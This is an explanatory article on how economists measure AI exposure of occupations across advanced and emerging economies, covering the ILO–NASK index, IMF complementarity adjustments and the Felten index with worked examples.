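# AI exposure and preparedness in advanced and emerging economies, and the role of high-skill service jobs

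## What AI exposure is and why the mix of jobs matters

AI exposure is the degree to which artificial intelligence could do or speed up the tasks in a job. Economists score occupations for exposure, then combine the scores with employment statistics to compare countries. Most recent work concerns generative AI, which produces text, code or images in response to instructions, and clerical, professional and managerial jobs score highest.

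Rich countries have many more such jobs than poor ones, so they measure as more exposed. About 32 per cent of employment in high-income economies is in exposed occupations, against about 15 per cent in low-income ones, according to *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a working paper of the International Labour Organization (ILO, the United Nations agency for labour) with two World Bank co-authors. These figures suggest that both the harms and the benefits of AI would fall mainly in rich countries.

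Yet many economists expect poorer countries to fare worse. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, estimated in a working paper that productivity gains from AI could help advanced economies outpace emerging markets, slowing the convergence of incomes, according to Global Neighbours' *AI boom raises fears of uneven economic gains*. Gmyrek and colleagues find that in developing countries, most workers whose jobs AI could take over already have internet access, while many of the workers it could help do not. They worry that the disruption might therefore arrive before the productivity gains.

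The World Bank is more hopeful. Its *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), which announced that year's World Development Report, says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. But the Bank also says governments must act quickly on electricity, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions, or AI could widen the gaps between countries.

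The International Monetary Fund (IMF) divides countries into advanced economies and emerging and developing economies, while the World Bank and the ILO group them by income level. A figure for "high-income countries" is therefore close to, but not the same as, a figure for "advanced economies".

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Exposure scores are based on the idea that a job is a set of tasks, some of which a technology can do. A nurse, for example, writes up notes, gives injections, calms relatives and plans shifts. A language model can draft the notes and perhaps the shift plan, but it cannot give injections. Researchers can therefore score AI's ability to do each task more meaningfully than its ability to do nursing as a whole.

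del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review by ILO and university researchers, set out the economic model that goes with this picture. A firm needs a list of tasks done before it has anything to sell. It gives each task either to a worker or to capital (machines and software), whichever costs less. Within a single task the worker and the machine are substitutes. Across tasks there is no such substitution: extra welding on a car assembly line will not make up for brakes that nobody fitted. As AI improves or gets cheaper, more tasks pass from workers to software, and the firm reorganises the work around what is left.

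Exposure scores leave out whether AI costs less than a worker, which matters a good deal for poorer countries. AI may be able to do a task in two countries but save firms money in only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software plus a human check costs $4 for a form that a clerk completes in half an hour. A firm that pays clerks $20 an hour saves $6 a form by switching. A firm that pays $5 an hour would lose $1.50 a form, so it keeps the clerk. Actual wage gaps are about this large. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives an average white-collar wage of $7,778 a month in the United States and $1,740 in India after adjusting for local prices. The adjustment raises the Indian figure, so the gap is even wider for a firm that buys its software at world prices.

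Murugan and colleagues define exposure as the time that current technology could save on a task or occupation. Tyna Eloundou and co-authors, who popularised the approach in 2024, counted a task as exposed if AI would halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Both definitions concern what is technically feasible, so a high score is not a forecast of job losses. They leave out cost, law, ethics and social acceptance, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list among the factors that determine whether and how fast firms adopt a technology.

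Economists have also criticised how task scores are combined into occupation scores. An occupation's score is usually the plain average of its task scores, as if each task contributed separately to the result, but tasks often depend on one another. If a loan officer has to visit a business before approving a loan, faster paperwork saves time, but the visits still limit how many loans the officer can approve. Another occupation with the same average score and no such bottleneck could change far more.

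### Automation, augmentation and preparedness

Automation means that AI does tasks in place of a worker, while augmentation means that AI helps a worker who stays in the job do more or better work. The same tool can be used for either. For example, a company can let a language model answer customers directly or have it draft replies for an employee to correct and send. The occupation's exposure score is the same in both cases, so the score alone can't be used to tell whether the worker gains or loses.

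The two words also don't determine what happens to employment and pay. Automation displaces workers from some tasks, but it also cuts costs, and if customers respond to lower prices by buying much more, the industry may employ more people. The bad case is what the economist Daron Acemoglu and co-authors call "so-so automation", in which the machine is only marginally better than the person, so workers are displaced but output barely rises. New technologies also create new tasks, such as piloting drones and developing apps.

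Augmentation can raise or lower wages. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues discuss an argument by David Autor and Neil Thompson that the effect depends on how AI changes the expertise a job requires. If AI removes the easy parts of a job, the remaining work demands more expertise, fewer people qualify for it, and pay tends to rise. But if AI supplies the expertise, more people can do the job and the wage premium for that expertise shrinks. A legal assistant with a good drafting tool might experience either effect, depending on which part of the work the tool takes over.

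The basic task model compares an economy before and after a new technology and assumes that displaced workers move smoothly into other work, perhaps at lower pay. In practice, workers spend time unemployed or find that their skills do not fit the vacancies. The assumption of a smooth move looks weakest where there are few other office jobs, as in most low-income countries.

Preparedness is a country's ability to adopt AI and absorb its effects. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index scores countries on their digital infrastructure, skills, institutions and labour-market policy. Adoption can fail because basic infrastructure is missing. The World Bank reports that nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access. Absorption is about whether workers who are no longer needed, such as bookkeepers, can find retraining,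 income support or another employer.

A country's exposure to AI depends on the jobs its people do, while its preparedness depends on the conditions around those jobs. Both tend to rise with national income, so it is hard to tell from a simple comparison of countries which one explains an outcome.

### How statisticians sort jobs across countries

To compare job mixes, economists need a common list of occupations, and the standard one is ISCO-08, the 2008 version of the International Standard Classification of Occupations. The ILO's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs or is meant to perform, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks are highly similar. ISCO-08 sorts occupations by the level and field of the skills they require.

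It has four levels: 10 major groups, 43 sub-major groups, 130 minor groups and 436 detailed occupations. Each level adds one digit to the code. A family doctor is in major group 2 (professionals), sub-major group 22 (health professionals), minor group 221 (medical doctors) and occupation 2211 (generalist medical practitioners).

Major groups 1 to 3 are managers, professionals, and technicians and associate professionals. A World Bank table, *Job Classification by ISCO Code, Skill Level, and Education Level*, classifies these three groups as high-skill and clerical workers, group 4, as medium-skill. Here, "high-skill service occupations" means groups 1 to 3, and "white-collar work" means groups 1 to 4.

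The word "service" is slightly imprecise here. Most people in groups 1 to 3 work in services such as finance, health, education, law and IT, but ISCO-08 classifies jobs by the work people do, regardless of industry. These groups therefore also include mining supervisors, oil refinery operators, and traditional chiefs and heads of village, who are classified as managers. Waiters, cashiers and hairdressers work in services too, but they belong to group 5, which counts as neither high-skill nor white-collar.

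A good deal of the office work that poorer countries sell abroad falls in group 4, just below the boundary with group 3. Call-centre agents, for example, are clerical support workers, so they are white-collar workers under the definition above but not in a high-skill service occupation, while software developers are in both categories.

### What the mix of jobs does to a country's score

The share of workers in each of these groups varies widely between countries. Murugan and colleagues use the latest ILO employment data for each country, mostly from 2024 or 2025, and find that white-collar work accounts for 61 per cent of employment in the United States, 14 per cent in India and 5 per cent in Mozambique. Farming's share is highest in Mozambique and lowest in the United States.

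| Country | White-collar work (groups 1–4) | Skilled farming, forestry and fishing (group 6) | All other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 0.4% | about 39% |
| India | 14% | 35% | 51% |
| Mozambique | 5% | 73% | 22% |

Hired farm labourers are in group 9 (elementary occupations), so the middle column leaves out some agricultural work in the United States and elsewhere.

A national exposure score turns such a table into one number. It is the average of the occupation scores, with each occupation counting in proportion to the people employed in it. In the notation of Murugan and colleagues, the exposure of country *i* is

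$$n_i = \frac{\sum_j c_{ij}\, e_j}{\sum_j c_{ij}}$$

where *e<sub>j</sub>* is the exposure score of occupation *j* and *c<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of people in country *i* who work in it. The score *e<sub>j</sub>* has no country index. An accountant counts the same in Maputo as in Chicago.

A simple case shows what the formula does. Take two kinds of work only, and invent a score of 0.45 for white-collar work and 0.15 for everything else. Then:

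- United States: 0.61 × 0.45 + 0.39 × 0.15 = 0.333
- India: 0.14 × 0.45 + 0.86 × 0.15 = 0.192
- Mozambique: 0.05 × 0.45 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.165

The American score is about 1.7 times the Indian one, solely because the two countries have a different mix of jobs. The calculation includes nothing about AI, wages, internet access or the quality of work. With these scores, each extra ten percentage points of white-collar employment adds 0.03 to a country's exposure.

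The simplified calculation comes close to the full one, in which Murugan and colleagues use 40 occupation groups and get 0.323, 0.217 and 0.162. It is furthest off for India, probably because the white-collar definition leaves out sales work, although AI can do a fair amount of it. Across 141 countries, the white-collar share alone accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in national exposure, compared with 77 per cent for national income. Counting sales workers as white-collar raises the share's figure to 96 per cent.

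Some of that fit is built into the method, because each occupation has the same score everywhere and only the mix of jobs can make countries differ. The fit is still informative because it shows that one crude division, between office work and all other work, captures nearly all the variation that 40 groups produce. It doesn't show whether people with the same job title do the same work in different countries, which Murugan and colleagues list as a limitation. They also note that their groups combine very different jobs, such as lawyers and musicians.

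Measuring exposure by number of workers understates the stakes in poorer countries. In a country like India, exposed jobs are few but include a large share of the well-paid ones. White-collar work is 14 per cent of employment in India but earns 30.4 per cent of all wages; in the United States it earns 74.2 per cent. Weighting the two invented scores by wages raises average exposure to 0.241 in India and 0.373 in the United States, so the ratio between them falls from 1.7 to about 1.5.

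Like any average over today's workforce, the formula counts only existing jobs. A country with hardly any office workers would get a low score even if AI were about to prevent office jobs that the country might otherwise have created over the next twenty years. Gmyrek and colleagues call this risk "white-collar bypass".

### The argument in four links

The argument that AI will widen income gaps between countries depends on four claims, and the conclusion would change if any of them were false.

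1. Job mix sets exposure. The larger the share of white-collar work in a country's employment, the more of its working time AI could save or take over.
2. The kind of job sets whether AI helps or replaces the worker. Some exposed jobs have responsibilities, settings and training that keep a person in charge (what the IMF calls complementarity), and others consist mostly of tasks that AI can do alone.
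3. Preparedness sets whether the gains arrive. Where connections, skills or institutions fall short, workers whom AI could help go without that help, while workers whom it could replace may lose their jobs anyway.
4. The difference accumulates into income gaps. If richer countries draw more productivity from AI year after year, convergence slows and may turn into divergence.

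## How many jobs are exposed in rich and poor countries

Most published estimates of AI exposure in poorer countries use the ILO–NASK index. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Generative AI and Jobs* how they built it for the ILO with NASK, a research institute of Poland's digital ministry. The World Bank has since adopted it. The index scores each civilian ISCO-08 occupation from 0 to 1 on how far generative AI could automate its tasks, then groups the occupations into levels of exposure. For its 2023 predecessor, the ILO relied mainly on the language model GPT-4 to score the tasks.

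### From Polish tasks to a global index

The documentation for ISCO-08 lists only 3,265 tasks to describe all the world's work. Poland's official classification lists 29,753 tasks across 2,541 occupations, each of which fits inside an ISCO-08 occupation. Poland's income is between that of the richest countries and that of the emerging economies. Because computers and internet access are widespread there, the researchers treat the country as close to the upper limit of what AI could automate.

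The researchers first had three language models score all the Polish tasks. All three rated clerical tasks the easiest to automate, but their other scores differed. For example, Gemini Flash 1.5 scored most tasks below 0.25 or above 0.6, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave more scores in between. The researchers could not tell which model to rely on, so they turned to workers.

Nearly 30,000 tasks were too many to rate by hand, so the researchers drew a sample of 2,861, large enough to represent each major group separately. The sample included 368 of the 8,715 tasks listed for professionals, for example, and 256 of the 768 listed for clerks. In an online survey, 1,640 people employed in Poland each rated 35 tasks from their own major group on a scale from 0 (no potential for automation) to 100 (full potential). After dropping 105 people who had answered "don't know" to most questions, the researchers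 had 52,558 ratings, or about 18 per task.

These ratings are weaker evidence than one might expect from their number. Half the respondents had never used generative AI, and another quarter used it only a few times a year. For 91.5 per cent of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar in their own jobs. The major groups are so broad that an accountant might have to rate the work of an actor.

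A panel of labour-market specialists from the ILO, NASK and the Polish labour ministry then reviewed 608 of the tasks, each representing a cluster of similar ones. They saw the workers' average rating for each task and could change it. They sharply cut the scores for manual tasks and raised the scores for some tasks that involve writing or calculation.

| Task | Workers | Experts | Adjusted score |
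|---|---|---|---|
| Welding by various methods | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Running a card game (dealing, checking bets, paying out) | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Estimating a household budget | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Keeping records of classes with children | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The figures in the last column are averages of scores from two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5. Each model received the task and both human scores, then produced its own score with reasons. The models then adjusted the scores for the other 2,253 sampled tasks, using the reviewed tasks as examples.

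In the last stage, GPT-4o scored the tasks that nobody had rated. Each prompt contained the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tasks from the sample, plus the 30 most similar to the task being scored. The researchers did not retrain the model. GPT-4o scored the ISCO-08 tasks first, and the team checked by hand the 364 whose scores had moved by more than a quarter since 2023. They settled 64 of these by group discussion and added those decisions to the model's examples. The model then scored the full Polish list.

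Occupation scores calculated from the ISCO-08 tasks and from the Polish tasks have a correlation of 0.92. This suggests the method is consistent, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because one model produced both sets of scores from much the same examples. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds more reassuring evidence, a correlation of 0.83 between the ILO–NASK scores and those that human raters gave for Eloundou and co-authors using American task descriptions. The ILO–NASK and Eloundou scores both still depend on people's opinions of what AI can do, and could share the same mistakes.

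### Means, spreads and gradients

As in most such indices, an occupation's score (μ) is the simple average of its task scores, because neither classification records how much time workers spend on each task. The researchers also calculate the standard deviation (σ), which measures how widely the task scores spread around that average. An occupation averages 0.5 whether AI could do half of every task or could do half the tasks completely and the rest not at all, but in the second case a person still has whole tasks to do.

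The two numbers together determine the exposure gradient:

| Category | Rule | Example (μ, σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | μ ≥ 0.6 and μ − σ ≥ 0.5 | Data entry clerks (0.70, 0.03) |
| Gradient 3 | 0.5 ≤ μ < 0.6 | Software developers (0.53, 0.07) |
| Gradient 2 | 0.4 ≤ μ < 0.5 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | Shopkeepers (0.43, 0.10) |
| Gradient 1 | μ < 0.4 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | Shop sales assistants (0.38, 0.16) |
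| Minimal exposure | μ < 0.5 and μ + σ between 0.4 and 0.5 | Lawyers (0.36, 0.09) |
| Not exposed | All others | Subsistence crop farmers (0.13, 0.05) |

Accounting and bookkeeping clerks have a mean exposure score of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The mean minus the standard deviation is 0.57, which is above 0.5, so they belong in gradient 4. Even their less exposed tasks tend to score above 0.5. Accountants, who are professionals, have a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Their mean is too low for gradient 4 and puts them in gradient 3.

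In their 2026 ILO–World Bank study, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler treat gradients 3 and 4 as leaning towards automation and gradients 1 and 2 as leaning towards augmentation. They cite some support for using the spread of exposure across tasks as well as the mean. Using American data from an online platform, Hampole and co-authors found that demand for labour fell as the average exposure of workers' tasks rose, but increased with the spread.

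The scores are too imprecise to draw a firm boundary between gradients 2 and 3. Accounting associate professionals, who assist accountants, have a mean of 0.49 and fall in gradient 2. That is only 0.02 below the mean for accountants, yet accountants are classed among the jobs that lean towards automation and their assistants among those that lean towards augmentation. When the researchers tested their scoring model on tasks it had not been trained on, its scores were off by 0.05 to 0.07 on average. Some of that error cancels out when task scores are averaged across an occupation, but twelve occupations have means between 0.49 and 0.51, and a slightly different set of raters could have moved several of them across the boundary.

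### The shares by income group

The four gradients cover 112 occupations. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues combined the scores with the ILO's global employment model, which uses estimates to fill gaps in national surveys, and found that these occupations employ 24 per cent of the world's workers. The share is 34 per cent in high-income countries, 25 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 20 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 11 per cent in low-income countries.

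The 24 per cent of world employment that is exposed to AI includes shop assistants and taxi drivers, most of whose work AI cannot do. Gradient 4, where most tasks have high automation potential, accounts for 3.3 per cent of world employment. *AI threatens one in four jobs* (UN News, 2025) presents the full 24 per cent as threatened.

The narrower range quoted earlier, from about 32 per cent to about 15, comes from Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, who applied the same scores to 135 countries. The share is 30 per cent or more in the United States and France, and 10 per cent or less in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. Rich countries are about three times as exposed as the poorest by the ILO's estimate, and about twice as exposed by this one. Since both teams used the same occupation scores, the difference must come from the employment data, the countries covered and the methods for filling gaps.

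To give each worker a score, researchers need the worker's detailed four-digit occupation code. The study lists household or labour force surveys for 49 countries, but only 26 of them have four-digit codes. India's survey has three-digit codes, and the American one records only the major groups. For most of the other countries, the team had totals for broad two-digit groups.

Such totals can combine jobs with very different scores. Sub-major group 33, business and administration associate professionals, includes loan officers, who score 0.60, and police detectives, who score 0.23. If a country reports only the total for group 33, readers cannot tell which of these jobs is more common there.

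Where a country lacked detailed data, the researchers used data from a "donor" country. An algorithm chose the closest match in the mix of major groups, internet use, region, income per person and population. The country then received the donor's average score for each major group. If the donor has many loan officers and few detectives, the other country is in effect treated as if it does too. This is a reasonable method, but more than 100 of the 135 countries take at least part of their detail from a donor, so a difference of a few percentage points between two of them may not be real.

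The data cover 135 countries but not China. These countries account for 67 per cent of world employment. Coverage is 99 per cent of employment in lower-middle-income countries and 82 per cent in low-income ones, but only 31 per cent in the upper-middle-income group, to which China belongs. Any average for that group describes countries such as Brazil, Mexico and Thailand, and adding Chinese data could change it considerably.

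### Automation exposure rises with income, augmentation exposure barely does

The total share of exposed jobs hides a sharp contrast between the gradients. The World Bank made this contrast the leading finding of its August 2026 announcement.

| Share of employment | High-income countries | Low- and middle-income countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards automation | 14.2% | 4.5% | 3.2 |
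| Leaning towards augmentation | 18.7% | 16.2% | 1.2 |
| Both | 32.9% | 20.7% | 1.6 |

Automation exposure accounts for about four-fifths of the difference between rich and poor countries in the share of jobs exposed to AI. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler find the same pattern across 135 countries. On these figures, poorer countries could benefit from AI nearly as much as richer ones, with a much smaller share of jobs at risk of automation.

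The World Bank's figures come from the ILO–NASK index and this same study, with the country set widened slightly to 137, so they are not a separate confirmation. The World Bank classes jobs in gradients 3 and 4 as highly exposed and more likely to be automated. It classes jobs in gradients 1 and 2 as having medium exposure, which it associates with AI complementing the worker. The announcement uses stronger terms, describing highly exposed jobs as "at risk" and medium-exposure jobs as ones where productivity could be "meaningfully boosted".

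Neither phrase fully fits the index. Gradient 3 includes software developers, journalists and economists, whose task scores average only a little over 0.5. The ILO researchers compared only gradient 4 with their older "automation" category. Their separate figures for men and women imply that gradient 4 accounts for roughly 6 per cent of employment in high-income countries, less than half the World Bank's 14.2 per cent.

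The augmentation figure has a bigger weakness, because the workers and experts surveyed rated only how far AI could automate each task. The researchers inferred from these ratings that AI would help workers in jobs with a low or middling average and some highly exposed tasks. They did not measure whether AI raises anyone's output.

The occupations in each gradient explain why the two kinds of exposure follow such different patterns. Of the 51 occupations in gradients 3 and 4, all but contact-centre salespeople are professional, technical or clerical. These are the jobs that poorer countries lack. Gradients 1 and 2 are also mostly office jobs, but they include shopkeepers, shop assistants, market stallholders, and drivers of cars, taxis and vans, who work in large numbers everywhere. Shop assistants make up 6.7 per cent of employment in Poland and 5.1 per cent in Guinea-Bissau, one of the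 world's poorest countries. Car, taxi and van drivers make up 1.6 per cent in Poland and 1.4 per cent in Guinea-Bissau.

The near-equality in augmentation exposure depends heavily on jobs that have only a slight link with AI. Taxi drivers have a mean score of 0.28, lower than lawyers (0.36) and chief executives (0.38). They count as exposed while lawyers and chief executives do not, because a driver's tasks vary so much that μ + σ reaches 0.51. Heavy truck drivers, at 0.46, fall just short. AI may well help a taxi driver in Bissau to plan routes or answer messages, but the driver is very unlikely to gain as much as a bank branch manager in Warsaw, whose job is also classed as leaning towards augmentation. The 16.2 per cent is best read as the share of workers with at least some tasks that AI could take on, whether or not they have an internet connection, and many do not.

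The automation side of the pattern is better supported. Poorer countries have fewer bookkeepers, bank tellers and programmers, and reclassifying a few occupations would not change that. Among college graduates, though, exposure differs little between countries. About 32.5 per cent of graduates in low-income countries work in exposed occupations, compared with 37.7 per cent in high-income ones. Low exposure in poor countries therefore reflects the small number of graduates more than any difference in the jobs graduates do.

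Those exposed jobs are also among the better ones. In Senegal, 30 per cent of workers in the richest fifth of households are exposed to AI, compared with 6 per cent in the poorest fifth. The gap is much smaller in Chile. A country can therefore have low exposure overall but high exposure among the families who buy homes, pay for schooling and provide much of the income tax.

### Why other estimates are higher or lower

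The ILO–NASK gradients classify about a quarter of all occupations as exposed. The IMF sets a lower threshold, counting every occupation above the median score as exposed, and arrives at 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 per cent in emerging markets and 26 per cent in low-income countries. When the World Bank applied a median cut-off to the ILO–NASK scores, it obtained similar shares. Most of the disagreement between "a third of jobs" and "60 per cent of jobs" in rich countries therefore comes from where each study sets the threshold, rather than from the state of the technology or the labour market.

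Murugan and colleagues avoid the problem by using no cut-off. Their measure is the average exposure score of a country's workers, calculated with the formula given earlier. Across 141 countries, it ranges from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. Every job, including farming, adds to the average, so even a country with almost no office work scores well above zero. Luxembourg's score therefore does not mean that 37 per cent of its jobs are exposed.

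Luxembourg's score, the highest, is about 2.6 times Burundi's, the lowest. The ILO, which uses a cut-off, finds a ratio of three to one even between averages for whole income groups, so the gap is noticeably smaller on the measure without one. A cut-off exaggerates differences when many jobs lie just below it in one country and just above it in another, but it also separates jobs that AI could change substantially from those it would barely affect. With an average, a small time saving for ten million farmers can count as much as a large one for a million clerks.

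All these measures show higher exposure in rich countries than in poor ones, and any reasonable method would give the same order. The size of the gap depends on the method, ranging from almost nothing for augmentation to more than three to one for automation.

### Women's jobs are more exposed than men's

In high-income countries, 41 per cent of women work in exposed occupations, compared with 28 per cent of men. Gradient 4 occupations employ 9.6 per cent of women and 3.5 per cent of men in these countries, and 4.7 and 2.4 per cent worldwide. The gap between women and men shrinks as national income falls, because poor countries have few of the clerical jobs that women in rich countries often hold.

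Women are more likely than men to hold automation-leaning jobs, even with the same education and in the same industry. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler ran a regression on about 1.4 million survey respondents, holding age, education, sector and urban location constant. Women's odds of being in an automation-leaning job rather than an unexposed one were about 2.4 times men's. For augmentation-leaning jobs, they were only 1.2 times men's. This suggests that in a bank or hospital with equally educated men and women, a larger share of the women would work in the secretarial and accounts offices.

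In their surveys, 17 per cent of women and 11 per cent of men in high-income countries are in gradients 3 and 4. The ILO's global model gives 24 per cent for women, so the size of the gap between women and men is uncertain even in the countries with the best data. In low-income countries, fewer than 3 per cent of either sex are in these gradients. That low share is only partly reassuring, because office work was one of the main ways women in today's rich countries entered paid employment.

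### Scores fixed in early 2025

The ILO researchers describe their estimates as a snapshot of the start of 2025 and as an upper limit on the number of jobs AI could affect if firms adopted it fully. But the limit applies only to the technology available then. The researchers used GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 to help set the scores. Both models are now well behind the best available, and the score of 0.53 for software developers looks low.

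Updating the scores would raise exposure, but the effect on the gap between countries depends on which tasks' scores rise. For example, suppose every occupation's mean score rose by 0.1 and its spread stayed the same. Lawyers and chief executives would move from minimal exposure into gradient 2, and accountants from gradient 3 into gradient 4, while subsistence farmers would remain unexposed. This would widen the gap. But shopkeepers would move from gradient 2 into gradient 3, and poorer countries have many shopkeepers, so their measured automation exposure could also rise sharply.

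Between the 2023 and 2025 indices, exposure scores rose for web developers, database specialists and several financial occupations as AI learned to handle images and carry out tasks in several steps. Scores fell for many clerical jobs because tasks such as taking minutes turned out to need more human effort than the researchers had assumed. If AI continues to improve fastest at specialised digital work, exposure will grow mainly in the countries where it is already highest.

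## High-skill service jobs: helped or replaced by AI

Judges and procurement clerks both spend much of the working day reading documents, which AI does well, and they rank sixth and seventh among American occupations on the most commonly used index of AI exposure. The index does not capture how much of each job people would let AI do unsupervised. A company may be willing to let software handle routine orders, but few countries would let it sentence defendants without supervision.

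The ILO's gradients separate such jobs by how much their tasks vary in exposure to AI. In *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, IMF economists Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) looked instead at how serious a mistake would be, who is responsible for the result and how long the training takes. They used these conditions to score each occupation's complementarity, meaning how likely AI is to help the worker rather than take over. They then reduced exposure scores more for occupations with higher complementarity.

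### How the Felten index measures exposure

The IMF economists started from an index that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021. It covers ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, and 52 human abilities, from memorisation to trunk strength. The abilities come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of nearly 1,000 occupations.

About 2,000 online gig workers, 200 for each application, judged how closely the applications relate to the abilities. Oral comprehension, for example, scored 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. Adding up an ability's ten scores gives its exposure to AI, *A<sub>j</sub>*. The exposure of occupation *i* is then a weighted average over its abilities:

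$$AIOE_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} A_j\, L_{ji}\, I_{ji}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} L_{ji}\, I_{ji}}$$

Here *L<sub>ji</sub>* is the prevalence of ability *j* in the occupation and *I<sub>ji</sub>* is its importance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that work needed only two abilities, oral comprehension, with an exposure of 6, and trunk strength, with an exposure of 1. A judge with weights (*L* times *I*) of 20 for comprehension and 1 for strength scores (6 × 20 + 1 × 1) / 21 = 5.8. A roofer with weights of 6 and 15 scores 2.4.

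As a result, office jobs score highest, led by genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries, while dancers score lowest. In *An assessment of occupational exposure to artificial intelligence in Italy*, Bank of Italy economists Dalla Zuanna, Dottori and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with Italian data on the same abilities. Document-sorting staff ranked first, magistrates second, and astrologers and fortune tellers 17th, one place above accountants. Astrologers need language and memory, but the index does not measure whether clients would pay for a machine's predictions.

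### Discounting exposure for complementarity

O\*NET also describes 57 "work contexts", the physical and social conditions of a job. Pizzinelli and colleagues picked 11 that they thought would make people reluctant to leave AI unsupervised or make doing so expensive. They added the level of preparation a job requires and sorted all 12 into six components.

| Component | What it includes | Why a person might stay in charge |
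|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussion, public speaking | Persuading a jury or explaining a diagnosis takes empathy |
| Responsibility | Answering for other workers' results and for people's health | Someone has to be accountable |
| Physical conditions | Outdoor work, closeness to other people | AI would need costly machinery |
| Criticality | Gravity of errors, freedom and frequency of decisions | People want a human check on serious decisions |
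| Routine | Little existing automation, unstructured work | The work is hard to reduce to rules |
| Skills | Education, training and experience required | Long training leaves room to teach the use of AI |

Every component has a score out of 100. The average of the six, divided by 100, is the occupation's complementarity, θ. It runs from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, with a median of 0.58. The adjusted exposure is

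$$C\text{-}AIOE_i = AIOE_i \times \bigl(1 - (\theta_i - \theta_{MIN})\bigr)$$

where θ<sub>MIN</sub> is the lowest score, 0.31. For an oral surgeon the bracket equals 1 − (0.78 − 0.31) = 0.53, so the surgeon keeps 53 per cent of the original exposure. An occupation with median complementarity keeps 73 per cent, and a hand cutter keeps all of it.

Judges have above-median complementarity, and clerical workers generally fall below the median. Suppose that a judge has a θ of 0.70 and a clerk 0.50, and that both have an exposure of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then:

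- Judge: 0.95 × (1 − (0.70 − 0.31)) = 0.95 × 0.61 = 0.58
- Clerk: 0.95 × (1 − (0.50 − 0.31)) = 0.95 × 0.81 = 0.77

The two jobs started with equal scores, but after adjustment the clerk's is a third higher. A higher adjusted score means a greater risk of replacement relative to other occupations, but it is not the probability of being replaced.

The size of the effect also depends on where the exposure scale starts. Statistics Canada's *Exposure to artificial intelligence in Canadian jobs* (2024) applies the same method and plots exposure scores from about 5 to 7. On that scale, the maximum discount would turn a 7 into 3.7, which is below an undiscounted 5. A professional with that discount could therefore rank as safer than a labourer whose work hardly overlaps with AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the labourer would stay at the bottom. The IMF's job counts avoid this problem because they depend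 only on whether an occupation is above or below the median for exposure and for complementarity.

### Results for six countries

Pizzinelli and colleagues applied the scores to survey data on workers aged 16 to 64 in two advanced economies and four emerging ones. Before the discount, about 40 per cent of British workers and almost 30 per cent of American workers are in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with less than 15 per cent in Brazil, Colombia and South Africa. India has the lowest exposure because so many Indians work in farming.

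The discount almost closes the gap in exposure between the two rich countries and Brazil, Colombia and South Africa. Managers and professionals, who are more common in rich countries, receive some of the largest discounts. Professionals make up nearly 30 per cent of workers in the United Kingdom but less than 10 per cent in India and South Africa. India's exposure barely changes because farm work had little exposure to discount.

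Only the risk of replacement converges in this way. The formula treats complementarity only as protection against replacement, so it gives less weight to the jobs that AI is most likely to improve. Counting jobs by type also shows the possible gains. The totals below come from *Gen-AI*, a follow-up IMF note by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024).

| Country | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | All high-exposure jobs |
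|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | about 37% | 32% | almost 70% |
| United States | about 30% | 29.7% | about 60% |
| Brazil | about 20% | about 20% | 41% |
| Colombia | about 20% | about 20% | nearly 40% |
| South Africa | about 20% | about 20% | nearly 40% |
| India | 14% | 12% | 26% |

The British and American figures in the first column are the total minus the low-complementarity share. The 2023 paper puts 51.9 per cent of British and 49.8 per cent of American workers in highly complementary occupations. Those shares must include jobs with low exposure, because adding them to the second column gives far more than the total.

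### The IMF's 60, 40 and 26 per cent

Cazzaniga and colleagues extended the count to 142 countries, using broader occupation groups. The IMF's best-known figures on AI and jobs come from this extended count.

| Country group | High complementarity | Low complementarity | All high-exposure jobs | Complementary share of exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% | 45% |
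| Emerging markets | 16% | 24% | 40% | 40% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% | 31% |

Countries in the same income group vary widely around the average. In advanced economies, the share of workers in exposed jobs with low complementarity ranges from 26 to 46 per cent. In low-income countries, the share in exposed jobs with high complementarity ranges from 2 to 35 per cent.

In October 2026, Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, still used the figures of 60 per cent for advanced economies and 40 per cent worldwide in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026). The underlying index dates from 2021 and covers what its creators call "narrow" AI, which includes language models but excludes software that acts on its own. Georgieva now lists building such software, known as AI agents, among the new kinds of work.

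### More to gain and more to lose

A country with a large high-skill service sector has many workers AI could make more productive. It also tends to have many clerks, technicians and other office workers AI could replace. The IMF economists therefore expect AI to bring larger gains for some workers and larger losses for others in advanced economies.

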